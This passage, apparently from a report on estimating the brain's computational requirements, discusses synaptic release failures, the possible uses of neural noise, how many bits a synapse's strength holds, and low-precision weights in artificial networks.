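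The table shows that if p were 0.2 in both species, the rat connection would fail completely on a third of spikes and the human one on about 1 in 70. The relative variation would be about half as large in the human connection.

The evidence on connections between pyramidal cells, which are much more numerous, is less direct. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* (Eichler, Kruse and colleagues, 2025) describes the human connections in the upper layers as reliable, prone to depression and very quick to recover. The corresponding rodent connections can facilitate or depress, and recover more slowly. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* (2026) reports that human responses returned to their starting size within half a second of a 30 Hz burst, while rodent responses did not. A high initial release probability would be expected to cause depression,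 but depression can have other causes.

De Kock and Feldmeyer found that the typical response is almost the same size in humans (0.48 millivolts) and mice (0.43 millivolts), but those figures pool experiments done under different conditions. Two research groups that studied both species found stronger connections in humans, which de Kock and Feldmeyer suggest could be due to either a higher release probability or a difference in receptors. *High Bandwidth Synaptic Communication and Frequency Tracking in Human Neocortex* (2014), however, found no significant difference in strength between human and mouse synapses.

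None of these comparisons of pyramidal cells measured release probability itself. *Sparse recurrent excitatory connectivity in the microcircuit* (2018), which recorded from both species, could not count failures directly, so it used the relative variation of the responses instead. By the formula, low variation can mean either a high p or a large n. The human tissue also comes from patients having surgery for epilepsy or tumours. Human cortical connections are probably more reliable than those of rodents, at least in the upper layers and onto fast-spiking cells, so failure rates measured in rodents may be too high for a human estimate.

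### Failure as a way to save energy

The brain can make reliable synapses when it needs them, by giving them more release sites. One explanation for why so many are unreliable is that releasing vesicles takes energy. In the energy budget that Yuan and colleagues use, each vesicle released takes about 164,000 ATP molecules, mostly to pump out the ions that enter the receiving neuron. A failed transmission saves this energy, although the neuron has already used energy to send the spike down the axon.

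A failure also loses information, so the saving has to be weighed against the loss. Suppose a neuron fires in a fraction s of time steps, independently of what it did before, and its synapse releases with probability p. The information that the synapse passes on in each step is

I = H(sp) − s × H(p)

where H(x) is the formula used earlier for the information in spikes and silences, with x as the probability. With s = 0.01, a perfectly reliable synapse passes on 0.081 bits per step, and one with p = 0.2 passes on 0.014. The unreliable synapse uses 20% as many vesicles but delivers only 17% as much information. It gets 6.8 bits from each vesicle, while the reliable one gets 8.1.

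In this simple case, then, failures do not make a synapse on its own more efficient. The argument for them depends on how much of its input the receiving neuron can use. In 2002, William Levy and Robert Baxter argued that failures can raise the information a neuron handles per unit of energy. A neuron with thousands of inputs receives far more information than its own few spikes can carry, so much of it is bound to be lost. Dropping some of it at the synapse, before the neuron has used energy on the current, barely reduces the information in its output and saves a lot of energy.

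Lu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2016, finding that release sites with a high release probability are more energy-efficient. Yuan and colleagues object that this calculation counted only the energy used on the sending side. Letting calcium in and pumping it out again takes energy whether or not a vesicle fuses, so frequent release produces more signals for the same energy on that side. But the receiving side uses much more energy, and the amount rises with every vesicle released.

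This objection weakens the case for high release probabilities, but it doesn't show that low ones are efficient. In the example above, energy use depends only on the number of vesicles released, and the reliable synapse still does better. Low release probability becomes efficient only if the extra information is of little use to the receiving neuron, as in Levy and Baxter's argument.

The simulation by Yuan and colleagues does not test this either. It adjusts the speed of the vesicle cycle until the synapse's energy use matches a target the modellers chose. In one run, the target was 820,000 ATP molecules per second, enough for five vesicles per second. The model synapse has five release sites and receives four spikes per second, which gives 20 opportunities for release each second, so the release probability has to settle at 0.25. The simulation shows how an energy supply could control release,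 but the chosen target determines the result.

Short-term changes in release also complicate the energy argument. Some neurons in the hippocampus fire in bursts when an animal enters a particular place. Mahajan and Nadkarni simulated bursts of about 3 to 30 spikes and measured how much information the number of vesicles released carried about the burst's firing rate. Without facilitation, synapses passed on much less information when each vesicle had less than a 10% chance of fusing. With facilitation as strong as in real rat synapses, typical synapses achieved about 95% or more of the best information rate for starting chances anywhere from 0.01% to 100%.

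Synapses without facilitation used fewer vesicles per bit than these did, but carried far less information in total. Making facilitation ten times stronger than in real synapses used much more energy and added little information. Mahajan and Nadkarni conclude that the synapse transmits nearly as much information as it can without using more energy than it needs to, which differs from maximising information per unit of energy. Their result also means that a synapse that fails on most isolated spikes can be quite dependable during a burst.

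Energy may not be the only reason for low release probabilities. Receptors that have just responded to transmitter can stop responding for a while. Freche and colleagues found in their simulation that cutting the release probability to a fifth made each successful release about five times as effective, because more receptors had recovered. Space is also a constraint, because a larger synapse with more vesicles would be more reliable but leave less room for other connections. Randomness may also help with inference and learning.

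### What the 2026 study measured

Malkin and colleagues propose that each synapse has its own energy budget, which limits how reliable it can be. They used the means and variances of responses in 95 recordings from five published sets of experiments on the visual cortex and hippocampus. Each recording covers the period before and after a procedure that changed the strength of a connection.

The energy budgets come from a model, because none of the experiments measured energy use. The model defines the budget, in arbitrary units, as

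E = 0.95 × (p/(1 − p))^(1/4) + 0.05 × n

The first term represents the energy used to pump out calcium, and the second the energy used to maintain vesicles. Malkin and colleagues chose these two terms and their weights by comparing how well different combinations fitted the recordings. They assume that a synapse sets n and p to make its responses as consistent as possible within its budget. This implies that μ²/σ² is proportional to E⁵, so at a given average strength, doubling the budget would make the variance 32 times smaller.

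The model calculates a synapse's starting budget from its measured mean and variance, using this same equation. The fifth-power law therefore follows from the model's assumptions, and nobody has observed it by measuring energy.

In a test against data, Malkin and colleagues predicted the variance of each connection after its strength had changed, using a rule fitted to the other connections. A budget that grew with the size of the change predicted the variance better than a fixed budget or the assumption that variance rises in proportion to the mean. This is evidence that connections become more reliable when their strength changes a lot, but it doesn't show that energy is the reason. Malkin and colleagues say that finding out would require experiments that alter a synapse's energy supply. Years earlier, Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that there was no proof of the energy explanation.

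### What failures mean for compute estimates

Leaving out the spikes that fail to release transmitter would lower Carlsmith's estimate of synaptic computation by a factor of five if only a fifth of the spikes reaching synapses succeed, or by a factor of two if half do. Either correction is small compared with his range, whose ends differ by a factor of 10,000.

Even this saving is hard to get in practice. A program that reproduces individual failures has to generate random numbers to decide which transmissions succeed. Generating a random number typically takes several operations, so it can easily take more computation than the additions it avoids. The program could instead give each connection a fixed strength equal to its average effect, npq. It would then need no random numbers, but it would have to do an addition for every spike that arrives, just as if every synapse were reliable.

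A fixed average works well when a neuron adds up many inputs and its response changes smoothly with the total. It can fail near the firing threshold. Suppose a neuron receives 100 simultaneous inputs, each with a release probability of 0.2, and fires if at least 25 of them release transmitter. The average is 20, so a model with fixed strengths would never fire. With random failures, the neuron fires about 13% of the time. If this variation matters for the task, a model can restore it by adding one random number to the neuron's total, which takes much less computation than generating one for each synapse.

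Carlsmith guesses that capturing this randomness would take few extra FLOPs. Paul Christiano told him that sampling from an approximate version of the distribution would take little computation. Many neural network models also leave synaptic randomness out altogether, though this is weaker evidence for the guess than it seems, since those models don't do everything a brain does.

Facilitation and depression are a better reason to add operations, because they make the average effect of a spike depend on the spikes before it, which one fixed number per connection can't represent. In Mahajan and Nadkarni's model, the chance of fusion jumps with each spike and then decays over about 150 milliseconds, while each used vesicle takes about two seconds to replace. An averaged version of the model could store two changing numbers for each synapse and update them when the next spike arrives. That would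 take perhaps ten to a few tens of operations per spike, which is more than Carlsmith's lower figure of one FLOP but less than his upper figure of 100.

De Schutter considers it an open question whether a simple distribution is enough to model release, because the brain may control the randomness of release in computationally complex ways. The brain is known to have some control over release. De Kock and Feldmeyer describe how acetylcholine, serotonin and adenosine can raise or lower release probability, and how transmitter that leaks from a synapse can affect release at its neighbours. If such signals change release slowly, or change it for many synapses together, a model can adjust the release probability occasionally with little extra computation. It would need much more computation if release at each site depended on a rapidly changing combination of many local signals.

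## Does noise in the brain do useful work?

Noise is variation in a neural response that is unrelated to what the response represents. Its sources include unreliable synapses and the ion channels in a neuron's membrane, which open and close partly at random. Many neuroscientists think some of this noise is useful, in which case a machine might need a substitute for it. If noise is only a nuisance, a machine can leave it out.

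The brain tolerates noise if it works well despite the noise, for example by averaging over many neurons. It exploits noise if it would work less well without it. Even then, a machine would have to copy the noise only if no other method could do the same job with fewer resources.

### Stochastic resonance

A moderate amount of noise can make a weak signal easier to detect. This effect, called stochastic resonance, requires a nonlinear system, such as a neuron with a firing threshold. Suppose a detector fires when its input exceeds 1, and a signal provides an input of 0.8. Without noise, the detector never fires. With random noise that has a standard deviation of 0.4, it fires 31% of the time when the signal is present and 0.6% of the time when it is absent. With noise ten times as strong, the figures are 48% and 40%, so firing is only weak evidence that the signal is present.

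In 1993, John Douglass and colleagues demonstrated stochastic resonance in sensory neurons that crayfish use to detect movement in water. They applied a weak rhythmic signal together with random noise, and the rhythm was clearest in the neurons' spikes at an intermediate noise level. McDonnell and Abbott point out in *What Is Stochastic Resonance?* (2009) that both the signal and the noise came from outside the animal. So although noise can help these neurons, the experiment doesn't show that crayfish use their own internal noise.

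A follow-up experiment came closer to testing this. In *Temperature Dependence and the Role of Internal Noise in Signal Transduction Efficiency*, Pantazelou, Dames and colleagues (1995) used temperature to change the noise inside the crayfish neurons. The signal became clearer as this noise rose, up to a maximum. But temperature affects much else in a neuron, so the noise may not have caused the improvement.

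In *Use of behavioural stochastic resonance by paddlefish for feeding*, Russell, Wilkens and Moss (1999) tested whether electrical noise helps paddlefish feed. Paddlefish find plankton by sensing weak electric fields, so the researchers passed random currents through the water while four young fish fed. At the best noise level, the fish struck at prey over a wider area, and the variance of the vertical distance to the prey rose about 1.6-fold. But the number of plankton they caught per minute did not rise significantly across the group. Strong noise almost stopped them feeding. Plankton swarms also produce electrical noise, so wild paddlefish may benefit from it, but this noise again comes from outside the animal.

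The main theoretical objection is that noise only makes up for a badly placed threshold. In the example above, a threshold of 0.5 would detect the signal perfectly without noise. McDonnell and Abbott reply that the best noise-free arrangement for a population of neurons can be too complicated for real neurons to achieve, so a simpler arrangement that benefits from noise may be more practical. This is a good reason for evolution to favor arrangements that use noise, but it matters less for a digital machine, which can store the input as the number 0.8 and pass it on without a threshold.

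McDonnell and Abbott also argue that to show a brain depends on its own noise, an experimenter would have to remove the natural variability from a healthy animal, change nothing else, and find that some ability got worse.

### Exploration and overfitting

An animal that learns by trial and error has to vary what it does, because it can't discover a better action by repeating the same one. The best-known evidence comes from songbirds. In 2005, Bence Ölveczky, Aaron Andalman and Michale Fee silenced a brain region called LMAN in young zebra finches, and the birds' practice songs immediately became less variable. The brain therefore seems to have a circuit that adds variability to behavior, but the experiment doesn't show that this variability depends on random events in molecules or synapses.

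Noise in individual synapses is less suited to exploration. If millions of synapses vary at once and an action succeeds, the animal learns little about which variation helped. Dold, Bytschok and colleagues (2018) argue in *Stochasticity from function* that synaptic noise varies in too many ways at once for efficient exploration. A program can avoid this problem by adding randomness only to the final choice, which takes about one random number per action.

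Noise might also protect against overfitting, which happens when a learner memorises accidental details of its examples and then does badly on new ones. Engineers reduce overfitting in artificial networks with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. Synapses that fail at random could have a similar effect. The brain may particularly need this protection, because Davidson and Houlden estimate that it has far more synapses than data points to learn from.

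There is little evidence that brains use noise in this way. In *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain*, Feng and Du (2026) argue that noise aids exploration and that having few neurons active at once reduces overfitting, but they do not test either idea. Even if they are right, dropout needs at most one random choice per unit at each training step, and engineers can also limit overfitting without randomness, for example by penalising large weights.

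### Sampling

The most developed proposal is that noise helps the brain represent uncertainty. A blurry image can have several interpretations. According to the sampling theory, the brain's activity moves among them and spends the most time on the most probable ones. Each momentary pattern of activity is a sample, and the variation between samples represents the uncertainty.

Buesing, Bill and colleagues (2011), in *Neural Dynamics as Sampling*, worked out how spiking neurons could do this. In their model, each neuron stands for a statement that is either true or false. When the neuron fires, the statement counts as true for a short, fixed time. The neuron's voltage equals the log-odds that the statement is true, given what the other neurons currently represent. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the statement is true and the probability that it is false.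 The neuron is more likely to fire when its voltage is higher.

For example, suppose the grass is wet in the morning. Neuron A stands for "it rained" and neuron B for "the sprinkler was on", and each has the value 1 for true or 0 for false. Let the probability of each combination be proportional to

exp(1.79A + 0.69B − 2.48AB)

The first two numbers measure how plausible each explanation is when the other is false. The negative number acts as an inhibitory connection between the neurons, because one explanation makes the other less necessary.

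| Rain (A) | Sprinkler (B) | Relative weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |

A network can arrive at these probabilities without calculating the table. The simplest method updates one neuron at a time:

1. Set A to 1 with probability 6/7 if B is 0, or 1/3 if B is 1.
2. Set B to 1 with probability 2/3 if A is 0, or 1/7 if A is 1.
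3. Repeat, keeping track of how often each neuron is 1.

In the long run, A is 1 for 70% of the time and B is 1 for 30%, which are the correct probabilities of rain and the sprinkler. Buesing and colleagues proved that a related method works for model neurons whose spikes have lasting effects.

Sampling takes time. The typical error after n independent samples is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true probability. For the probability of rain, this is about 9 percentage points after 25 samples and 5 after 100. If the cortex produces an independent sample every 20 milliseconds, 25 samples take half a second and 100 take two seconds. In *Ensembles of Spiking Neurons with Noise Support Optimal Probabilistic Inference*, Legenstein and Maass (2014) addressed this delay by using a group of neurons for each variable instead of one, which lets the network follow rapidly changing probabilities but requires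 more neurons.

The 20-millisecond figure comes from *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex*, in which Orbán, Berkes and colleagues (2016) tested the theory against recordings from cats and monkeys. They set most of their model's parameters from the statistics of natural images and fitted only three to neural data. The model predicts that responses become less variable when an image appears, and less variable still if its contrast is high, because the viewer is then less uncertain about what is there. Rotating a pattern should change the average response much more than the variability. The recordings matched these predictions. Festa, Aschner and colleagues (2021) found further support in recordings from macaques, reported in *Neuronal variability reflects probabilistic inference tuned to natural image statistics*.

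These results show that variability is related to uncertainty, but other theories predict this too. *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability* (Hénaff, Boundy-Singer and colleagues, 2020) proposes that uncertainty is encoded in how much neurons' gain varies. Gain is how strongly a neuron responds to a given input. The researchers found support for this in recordings from monkeys. In their account, the pattern of activity at a given moment need not represent one possible interpretation of the image.

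Sampling may not need noisy components either. Pecevski, Buesing and Maass (2011), in *Probabilistic Inference in General Graphical Models through Sampling in Stochastic Networks*, describe variability as a necessary ingredient of this kind of computation. But Dold and colleagues built a version in which every neuron follows fixed rules. They simulated 100 networks of six neurons and gave each network spikes from the others in place of noise. After training, the median Kullback–Leibler divergence between the networks' samples and the correct probabilities, which is zero for a perfect match, was 0.00106, compared with 0.00105 for networks with truly random input. Sampling therefore requires enough irregularity, which a network's ordinary activity can provide.

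### Replaying rare events

Zhang, Herman and Chao propose a related use for noise, in imagining or replaying past events. In their September 2026 preprint, *Neural noise enables accurate internal simulation of rare events*, they trained a model network on a sequence of 6,000 events, some common and some rare. They then removed the input and let the network generate sequences by itself.

Without noise, the network settled into a loop. In one example it skipped many of the common events, so the rare ones appeared too often. In another it kept cycling through common events and never reached the rare ones, even though its connections had stored the transitions leading to them. Moderate noise brought the frequency of rare events close to the correct value in both cases, but too much noise destroyed the order the network had learned. Without noise, the network did not accurately reproduce both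 the frequencies and the order at any of the parameter settings tested.

The study is a simulation and was not tested in animals. Zhang and colleagues also kept the connections fixed during replay, so, as they acknowledge, the results do not show that noise improves learning. The loops arise largely because the noiseless network always takes the option with the strongest support. A program could store the probability of each transition and use one random number to choose each event. The simulated network uses one random number per unit per millisecond, which comes to 40,000 per simulated second for 40 units.

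### How much of the variability is noise?

A neuron seldom responds to the same stimulus in exactly the same way twice. Researchers often treat this trial-to-trial variability as noise. The neuroscientist Romain Brette objects that a varying response does not show that the neuron behaves randomly. The state of the neuron and its neighbours changes between trials, and these changes may be meaningful.

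Single neurons can be reliable when an experimenter controls their input. In 1995, Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski repeatedly injected the same electric current into neurons in slices of rat cortex. When the current was constant, the timing of the spikes drifted from one trial to the next. When it fluctuated, as natural input does, the spikes recurred at the same times to within a millisecond. This suggests that most variability comes from a neuron's inputs and not from the way it generates spikes. The injected current bypassed the synapses, so the experiment did not measure failures of neurotransmitter release.

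Some of the variation in those inputs is related to movement. In one experiment, researchers recorded about 11,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice that were free to run on a ball, mostly in darkness. About 67% of the variation in the 128 strongest patterns of shared activity was reliable, meaning that a separate group of neurons showed it too. Movements of the mouse's face predicted 21% of the total variation. This activity continued when the researchers showed the mice images, but it barely interfered with the response to them, because the two mostly involved different combinations of the same neurons.

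*Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements* (Musall et al., 2019) reports a similar effect in animals performing a task they had learned well. Movements dominated activity across the cortex, especially movements that the task did not require. An experimenter who didn't record these movements would see their effects as noise.

Movement explains only part of the variation, though. In a region at the front of the mouse brain, *Anterior cingulate cortex mixes retrospective cognitive signals and ongoing movement signatures* found that movements and task events together predicted about 33% of the variation in an average neuron's activity. In fruit flies, most neurons tracked running and flailing, but *The spatial and temporal structure of neural activity across the fly brain* found a lot of complex activity that did not directly correlate with behaviour. The unexplained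 variation could be noise or signals that nobody has identified yet.

Neural responses may show very little noise when researchers can track the relevant input closely. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded neurons that respond to touch while mice felt objects with their whiskers. The usual benchmark for noisy firing is a Poisson process, in which spikes occur independently at random and the variance of the spike count equals its mean. The touch responses varied less than this, and their variance was often as low as possible. Because a neuron can't fire a fraction of a spike, one that averages 0.3 spikes per touch must have a variance of at least 0.21, compared with 0.3 for a Poisson process.

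The strongest evidence for real noise comes from London, Roth and colleagues, in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (2010). From recordings in living rats, they estimated that when one neuron in the cortex fires an extra spike, the neurons it connects to fire about 28 additional spikes in total. Each of those can cause more, so one random release of transmitter could soon change the detailed pattern of activity in a whole network. They concluded that the cortex probably carries information mainly in firing rates, because exact spike times would be too easily disturbed.

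This is compatible with Mainen and Sejnowski's result, because each neuron can respond reliably to its input while the network magnifies tiny differences. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) found both effects in a detailed simulation of rat cortex. Random transmitter release made the activity diverge rapidly between runs, but weak input from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals, could briefly overcome this and produce reliable spike times. Exact timing may therefore be informative just after a stimulus even if it is mostly noise at other times.

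If much of the detailed pattern of spikes is magnified noise, the brain must tolerate it, and a machine does not need to reproduce it spike by spike. If the variation instead represents movements or internal states, a machine might need to reproduce some of it. The usual estimate of the brain's computation already counts every spike, so this would not raise the estimate, but it would weaken the case for lowering it.

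### The cost of random numbers

Digital computers usually generate random numbers with a fixed formula whose output looks random. A common one, xorshift, takes six simple operations to produce 64 random-looking bits. The table below allows ten operations per random number and assumes 10¹¹ neurons, 10¹⁴ synapses and an average firing rate of 1 Hz.

| Where the model adds noise | Random numbers per second | Operations per second |
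|---|---|---|
| Each neuron, every 20 milliseconds | 5 × 10¹² | 5 × 10¹³ |
| Each neuron, every millisecond | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Each synapse, when a spike arrives | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Each synapse, every millisecond | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁸ |

Noise in the first row would add only 5% to Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The next two rows would roughly double it, a small change compared with the uncertainty in that estimate. Random numbers that follow a bell curve take more operations to generate, perhaps a few tens each. But deciding whether a synapse releases transmitter may need only eight random bits, enough to set the probability to within half a percentage point. One xorshift output could then supply enough bits for eight synapses, so generating them would take less than one operation per synapse.

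Producing randomness takes more resources on some hardware than on others. On neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons and synapses, generating noise and distributing it to the neurons uses power and communication capacity. Dold and colleagues present avoiding this as an advantage of using the network's own activity instead of generated noise.

Most of the computation in sampling comes from repetition. A network that needs 100 samples must run long enough to produce them, whatever the source of its randomness. Estimates based on the brain's spikes already include this repetition. A machine can sometimes avoid it by calculating the probabilities directly, which takes only four terms in the wet-grass example. But 40 true-or-false statements have about 10¹² combinations, so a machine would probably also need sampling or another approximation. If it used sampling, it would need randomness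 but would not have to copy the brain's noise.

The argument that noise takes little computation to simulate would fail if a machine had to reproduce independent fluctuations at every synapse all the time, as in the last row of the table. To show that a machine must do this, researchers would first need to find that suppressing synaptic noise in an animal impairs some ability. They would then need to show that a model can recover the ability with noise at every synapse, but not with one random number per neuron or with irregular activity from the rest of the network.

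## How precisely does a synapse store its strength?

A synapse's response varies from spike to spike because neurotransmitter release is partly random, but learning sets the average response, which has to last as long as the memory does. If the synapse maintains that average only roughly, a machine can represent it with few bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no choice. The best-known measurement is 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish about 26 strengths. Engineers traditionally stored each weight in an artificial network as a 32-bit number, though many now use four bits.

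### Matched pairs of synapses

Most excitatory synapses in the cortex and hippocampus sit on spines, tiny bulbs that stick out from a dendrite. Stronger synapses have larger spine heads, so anatomists estimate strength from head volume. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, used electron microscope images to reconstruct a block of rat hippocampus about six thousandths of a millimetre across. The largest of its 287 complete spine heads had about 60 times the volume of the smallest.

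Bartol and colleagues measured precision by comparing pairs of synapses with the same history. Occasionally one axon forms two synapses on the same dendrite. Both get the same incoming spikes and experience nearly the same activity in the receiving neuron, so if that history precisely determines strength, the two spines should be the same size. The team found 17 suitable pairs, some in tissue from two other rats. The median relative variation in spine size within a pair was 0.083. It was 0.39 for synapses that shared an axon but were on different dendrites, and these matched no better than random pairs.

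They converted this precision into bits as follows:

1. Assume that a given history produces spines whose sizes vary with a standard deviation of 8.3% of the mean.
2. Count two sizes as distinguishable if an observer could tell them apart 69% of the time, a common threshold in studies of perception. Each size then has to be about 17% larger than the one below it.
3. Count how many such steps fit into a 60-fold range: log 60 / log 1.17 ≈ 26.
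4. Take the base-2 logarithm, because n bits can label 2ⁿ different values: log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits.

Such precision is surprising because a single spike often releases no transmitter at all. Bartol and colleagues propose that synapses average their activity over time. With a release probability of 0.2, reducing the random variation to 8.3% would take 581 spikes, or nearly ten minutes at 1 Hz. Other sources of noise would lengthen this time. Averaging is plausible because enzymes in the spine add up calcium signals over minutes to hours.

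Bartol and colleagues call 4.7 bits a minimum, because errors in measuring the spines could make matched pairs look less alike than they are. But their calculation can also overestimate the figure, because it treats each step as a separate message even though a spine can easily land a step away from its partner. A stricter measure is how much a shared history narrows the difference between two spines. The median difference drops from 0.39 to 0.083, which is nearly fivefold and corresponds to a little over 2 bits. This rough calculation suggests that the 17 pairs are evidence for less than half of the 4.7 bits.

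The figure also describes storage rather than transmission. *Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance* (Stone, 2026) estimates that a spike that produces a response transmits up to 3.58 bits on average. That number depends on how clearly the response stands out from noise, and it doesn't measure how many strengths a synapse can hold.

### Later measurements

Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the same block of tissue. They sorted all the spines into bins as wide as the median difference within ten matched pairs, and got 24 sizes. Because the spines were spread unevenly across the bins, the result was 4.1 bits rather than the 4.59 that an even spread would have given.

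The new method is much less sensitive to unusual spines. Adding one very large spine from another study raises its count from 24 to 25 and the older method's count to 39. But the new method still has the other weakness. Each bin is as wide as the median difference between partners, so half of the matched pairs differ by more than a bin's width.

Estimates for the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus, were lower. Bromer, Bartol and colleagues (2018), in *Long-term potentiation expands information content of hippocampal dentate gyrus synapses*, estimated 6.5 distinguishable sizes, or 2.7 bits. They also stimulated the pathway to these synapses in living rats to produce long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in synaptic strength. Half an hour later, the spines varied more widely in size and the estimate was 12.9 sizes, or 3.7 bits. With the newer binning method, Samavat, Bartol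 and colleagues (2022), in *Regional and LTP-Dependent Variation of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity in Rat Hippocampus*, got 5 sizes (2 bits) before potentiation and 10 (3 bits) after.

The dentate gyrus data also show a problem with the method. Before potentiation, the matched pairs had a median variation of 0.46, the same as random pairs. The formula still gives 2.7 bits, because it measures how many steps of a given width fit into the range, regardless of whether a spine's history affects its size. After potentiation, the matched pairs looked more alike than random ones (0.26 against 0.47), but there were only eight of them, and the change from the unpotentiated pairs was not statistically significant.

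Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, gathered published spine measurements from several mammals, including humans, and calculated the entropy of the sizes, a measure of how varied they are at a given resolution. Spine volume and surface area each had an entropy of about 2 to 3 bits, nearly the maximum possible for sizes with the same average. They interpret this as efficient use of space and energy. High entropy is necessary for storing a lot of information, but random growth and shrinkage would also produce it.

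### Evidence for two-state synapses

Some synapses may have only two settings. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, a theoretical paper, cites as evidence experiments in which researchers paired incoming spikes with activity in the receiving neuron. The responses of what were probably single synapses switched abruptly up or down. A two-state synapse stores at most one bit, but it can resist small chemical disturbances that would gradually shift a continuous value.

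The largest anatomical test, *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* (Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues, 2022), mapped 1,960 synapses between pyramidal cells in the upper layers of one mouse's visual cortex. On a logarithmic scale, two overlapping bell curves fit the spine sizes better than one. A typical spine in the group of larger spines had about 4.5 times the volume of a typical spine in the group of smaller ones.

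In 160 cases, one neuron made exactly two synapses on another, often on different branches. The model put both synapses in the small group 49% of the time, both in the large group 33% of the time, and one in each 18% of the time. After the researchers accounted for group, the remaining differences in size showed no significant correlation between the paired synapses. The two synapses' shared history therefore seems to have determined only which group each belonged to, which is at most one bit of information.

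This looks inconsistent with the closely matched pairs in the rat hippocampus, but Bartol's pairs were very close together on one dendrite, whereas half of Dorkenwald's were more than 46 micrometres apart. Dorkenwald and colleagues suggest that the graded part of a synapse's size may come from spontaneous fluctuations or from signals local to one stretch of dendrite. If local signals are responsible, only neighbouring synapses would match closely. The two size groups disappear when the analysis includes inputs from cells outside the mapped set, so the result may apply to only some connections. Dorkenwald and colleagues consider a true two-state switch somewhat more likely than the alternatives, but call their argument tentative.

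### How much storage the brain's synapses provide

Multiplying the bits per synapse by the number of synapses, and dividing by eight to convert to bytes, gives the total storage.

| Basis | Bits per synapse | 10¹⁴ synapses | 10¹⁵ synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state synapses | 1 | 13 terabytes | 130 terabytes |
| Bromer and colleagues, before potentiation | 2.7 | 34 terabytes | 340 terabytes |
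| Samavat and colleagues, 2024 | 4.1 | 51 terabytes | 510 terabytes |
| Bartol and colleagues | 4.7 | 59 terabytes | 590 terabytes |

The uncertainty about the number of synapses affects the total more than the disagreement about bits per synapse does. All four rows also apply a figure from a small part of a rodent's brain to every synapse in a human's.

The totals leave out the wiring. The strengths are useless without a record of which neurons each synapse connects, and identifying one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits. Recording one partner for every synapse this way would need about 460 to 4,600 terabytes, nearly eight times as much as the strengths. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) considers descriptions that also record each synapse's location and the size of its two sides.

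Learning can also change the wiring, because neurons form new synapses and remove old ones. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* therefore separates the information in synaptic strengths from the information in the choice of targets. According to a formula in *Hebbian Wiring Plasticity Generates Efficient Network Structures for Robust Inference*, the wiring holds H(ρ)/ρ bits per actual connection, where ρ is the probability that each possible connection exists and H is the entropy formula used earlier for spikes. In one pathway of the mouse hippocampus, about 6% of possible connections exist, which gives 5.5 bits, slightly more than the 4.7 bits for strength.

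These are capacities, and the brain may use only part of them. The brain would have to store about 500,000 bits every second to fill 59 terabytes over 30 years. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from memory tests that people retain about 10⁹ bits over a lifetime, roughly a tenth of a gigabyte. His tests covered material such as words, pictures and music, and left out much of what a brain learns about seeing and moving. Still, synaptic capacity is more than 100,000 times his figure, which makes it a poor estimate of how much a person knows.

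### Low-precision artificial networks

Quantization means storing the numbers in an artificial network with few bits each. A four-bit weight can take only 16 values. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.437 rounds to 0.4. Engineers usually give each small group of weights its own spacing between values, which takes a little extra storage but keeps the rounding errors small.

They can round the weights after training, or include the rounding during training so that the network learns to compensate. The second approach usually works better at very low precision. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) cites a 2015 result by Matthieu Courbariaux and colleagues that networks remain competitive with only two values per weight, and 2024 work by Shuming Ma and colleagues that trained language models with three values (−1, 0 and 1). Each of these ternary weights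 takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits.

In 2025 Ma and colleagues at Microsoft released a ternary language model with about two billion parameters. It averaged 54.2 on a set of standard tests, compared with 55.2 for Qwen2.5 1.5B, a model of similar size with 16-bit weights. The ternary model's weights took 0.4 gigabytes of memory, compared with 2.6 for Qwen's. The two models were trained on different data, so the one-point gap does not measure the effect of precision alone.

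Four-bit weights are common in large models. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, both released in 2025, store most of their weights in four bits. *From generative AI to the brain* (2025) compares the 16 values of a four-bit weight with the limited number of strengths in a synapse, and *More than MACs* describes four bits as similar to the precision of biological synapses.

Training at four bits is harder because the calculations that update the weights must also run at low precision. In September 2025, researchers at NVIDIA trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion pieces of text, doing most of the arithmetic in four bits but keeping some sensitive layers at higher precision. It scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62% for a version trained in eight bits.

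Precision can still matter. In 2024 Tanishq Kumar and colleagues found that rounding weights after training does more damage to models trained on more data for their size, likely because these models store more information in each weight and so have less precision to spare.

### Bits of knowledge per parameter

The number of bits used to store a weight is only an upper limit on the information it holds. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) measured how much factual knowledge a network holds by training language models on artificial facts, such as a country and its capital, and counting how many they could recall. After enough training, the models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even with eight-bit weights. At that rate, a model with seven billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which the researchers estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together.

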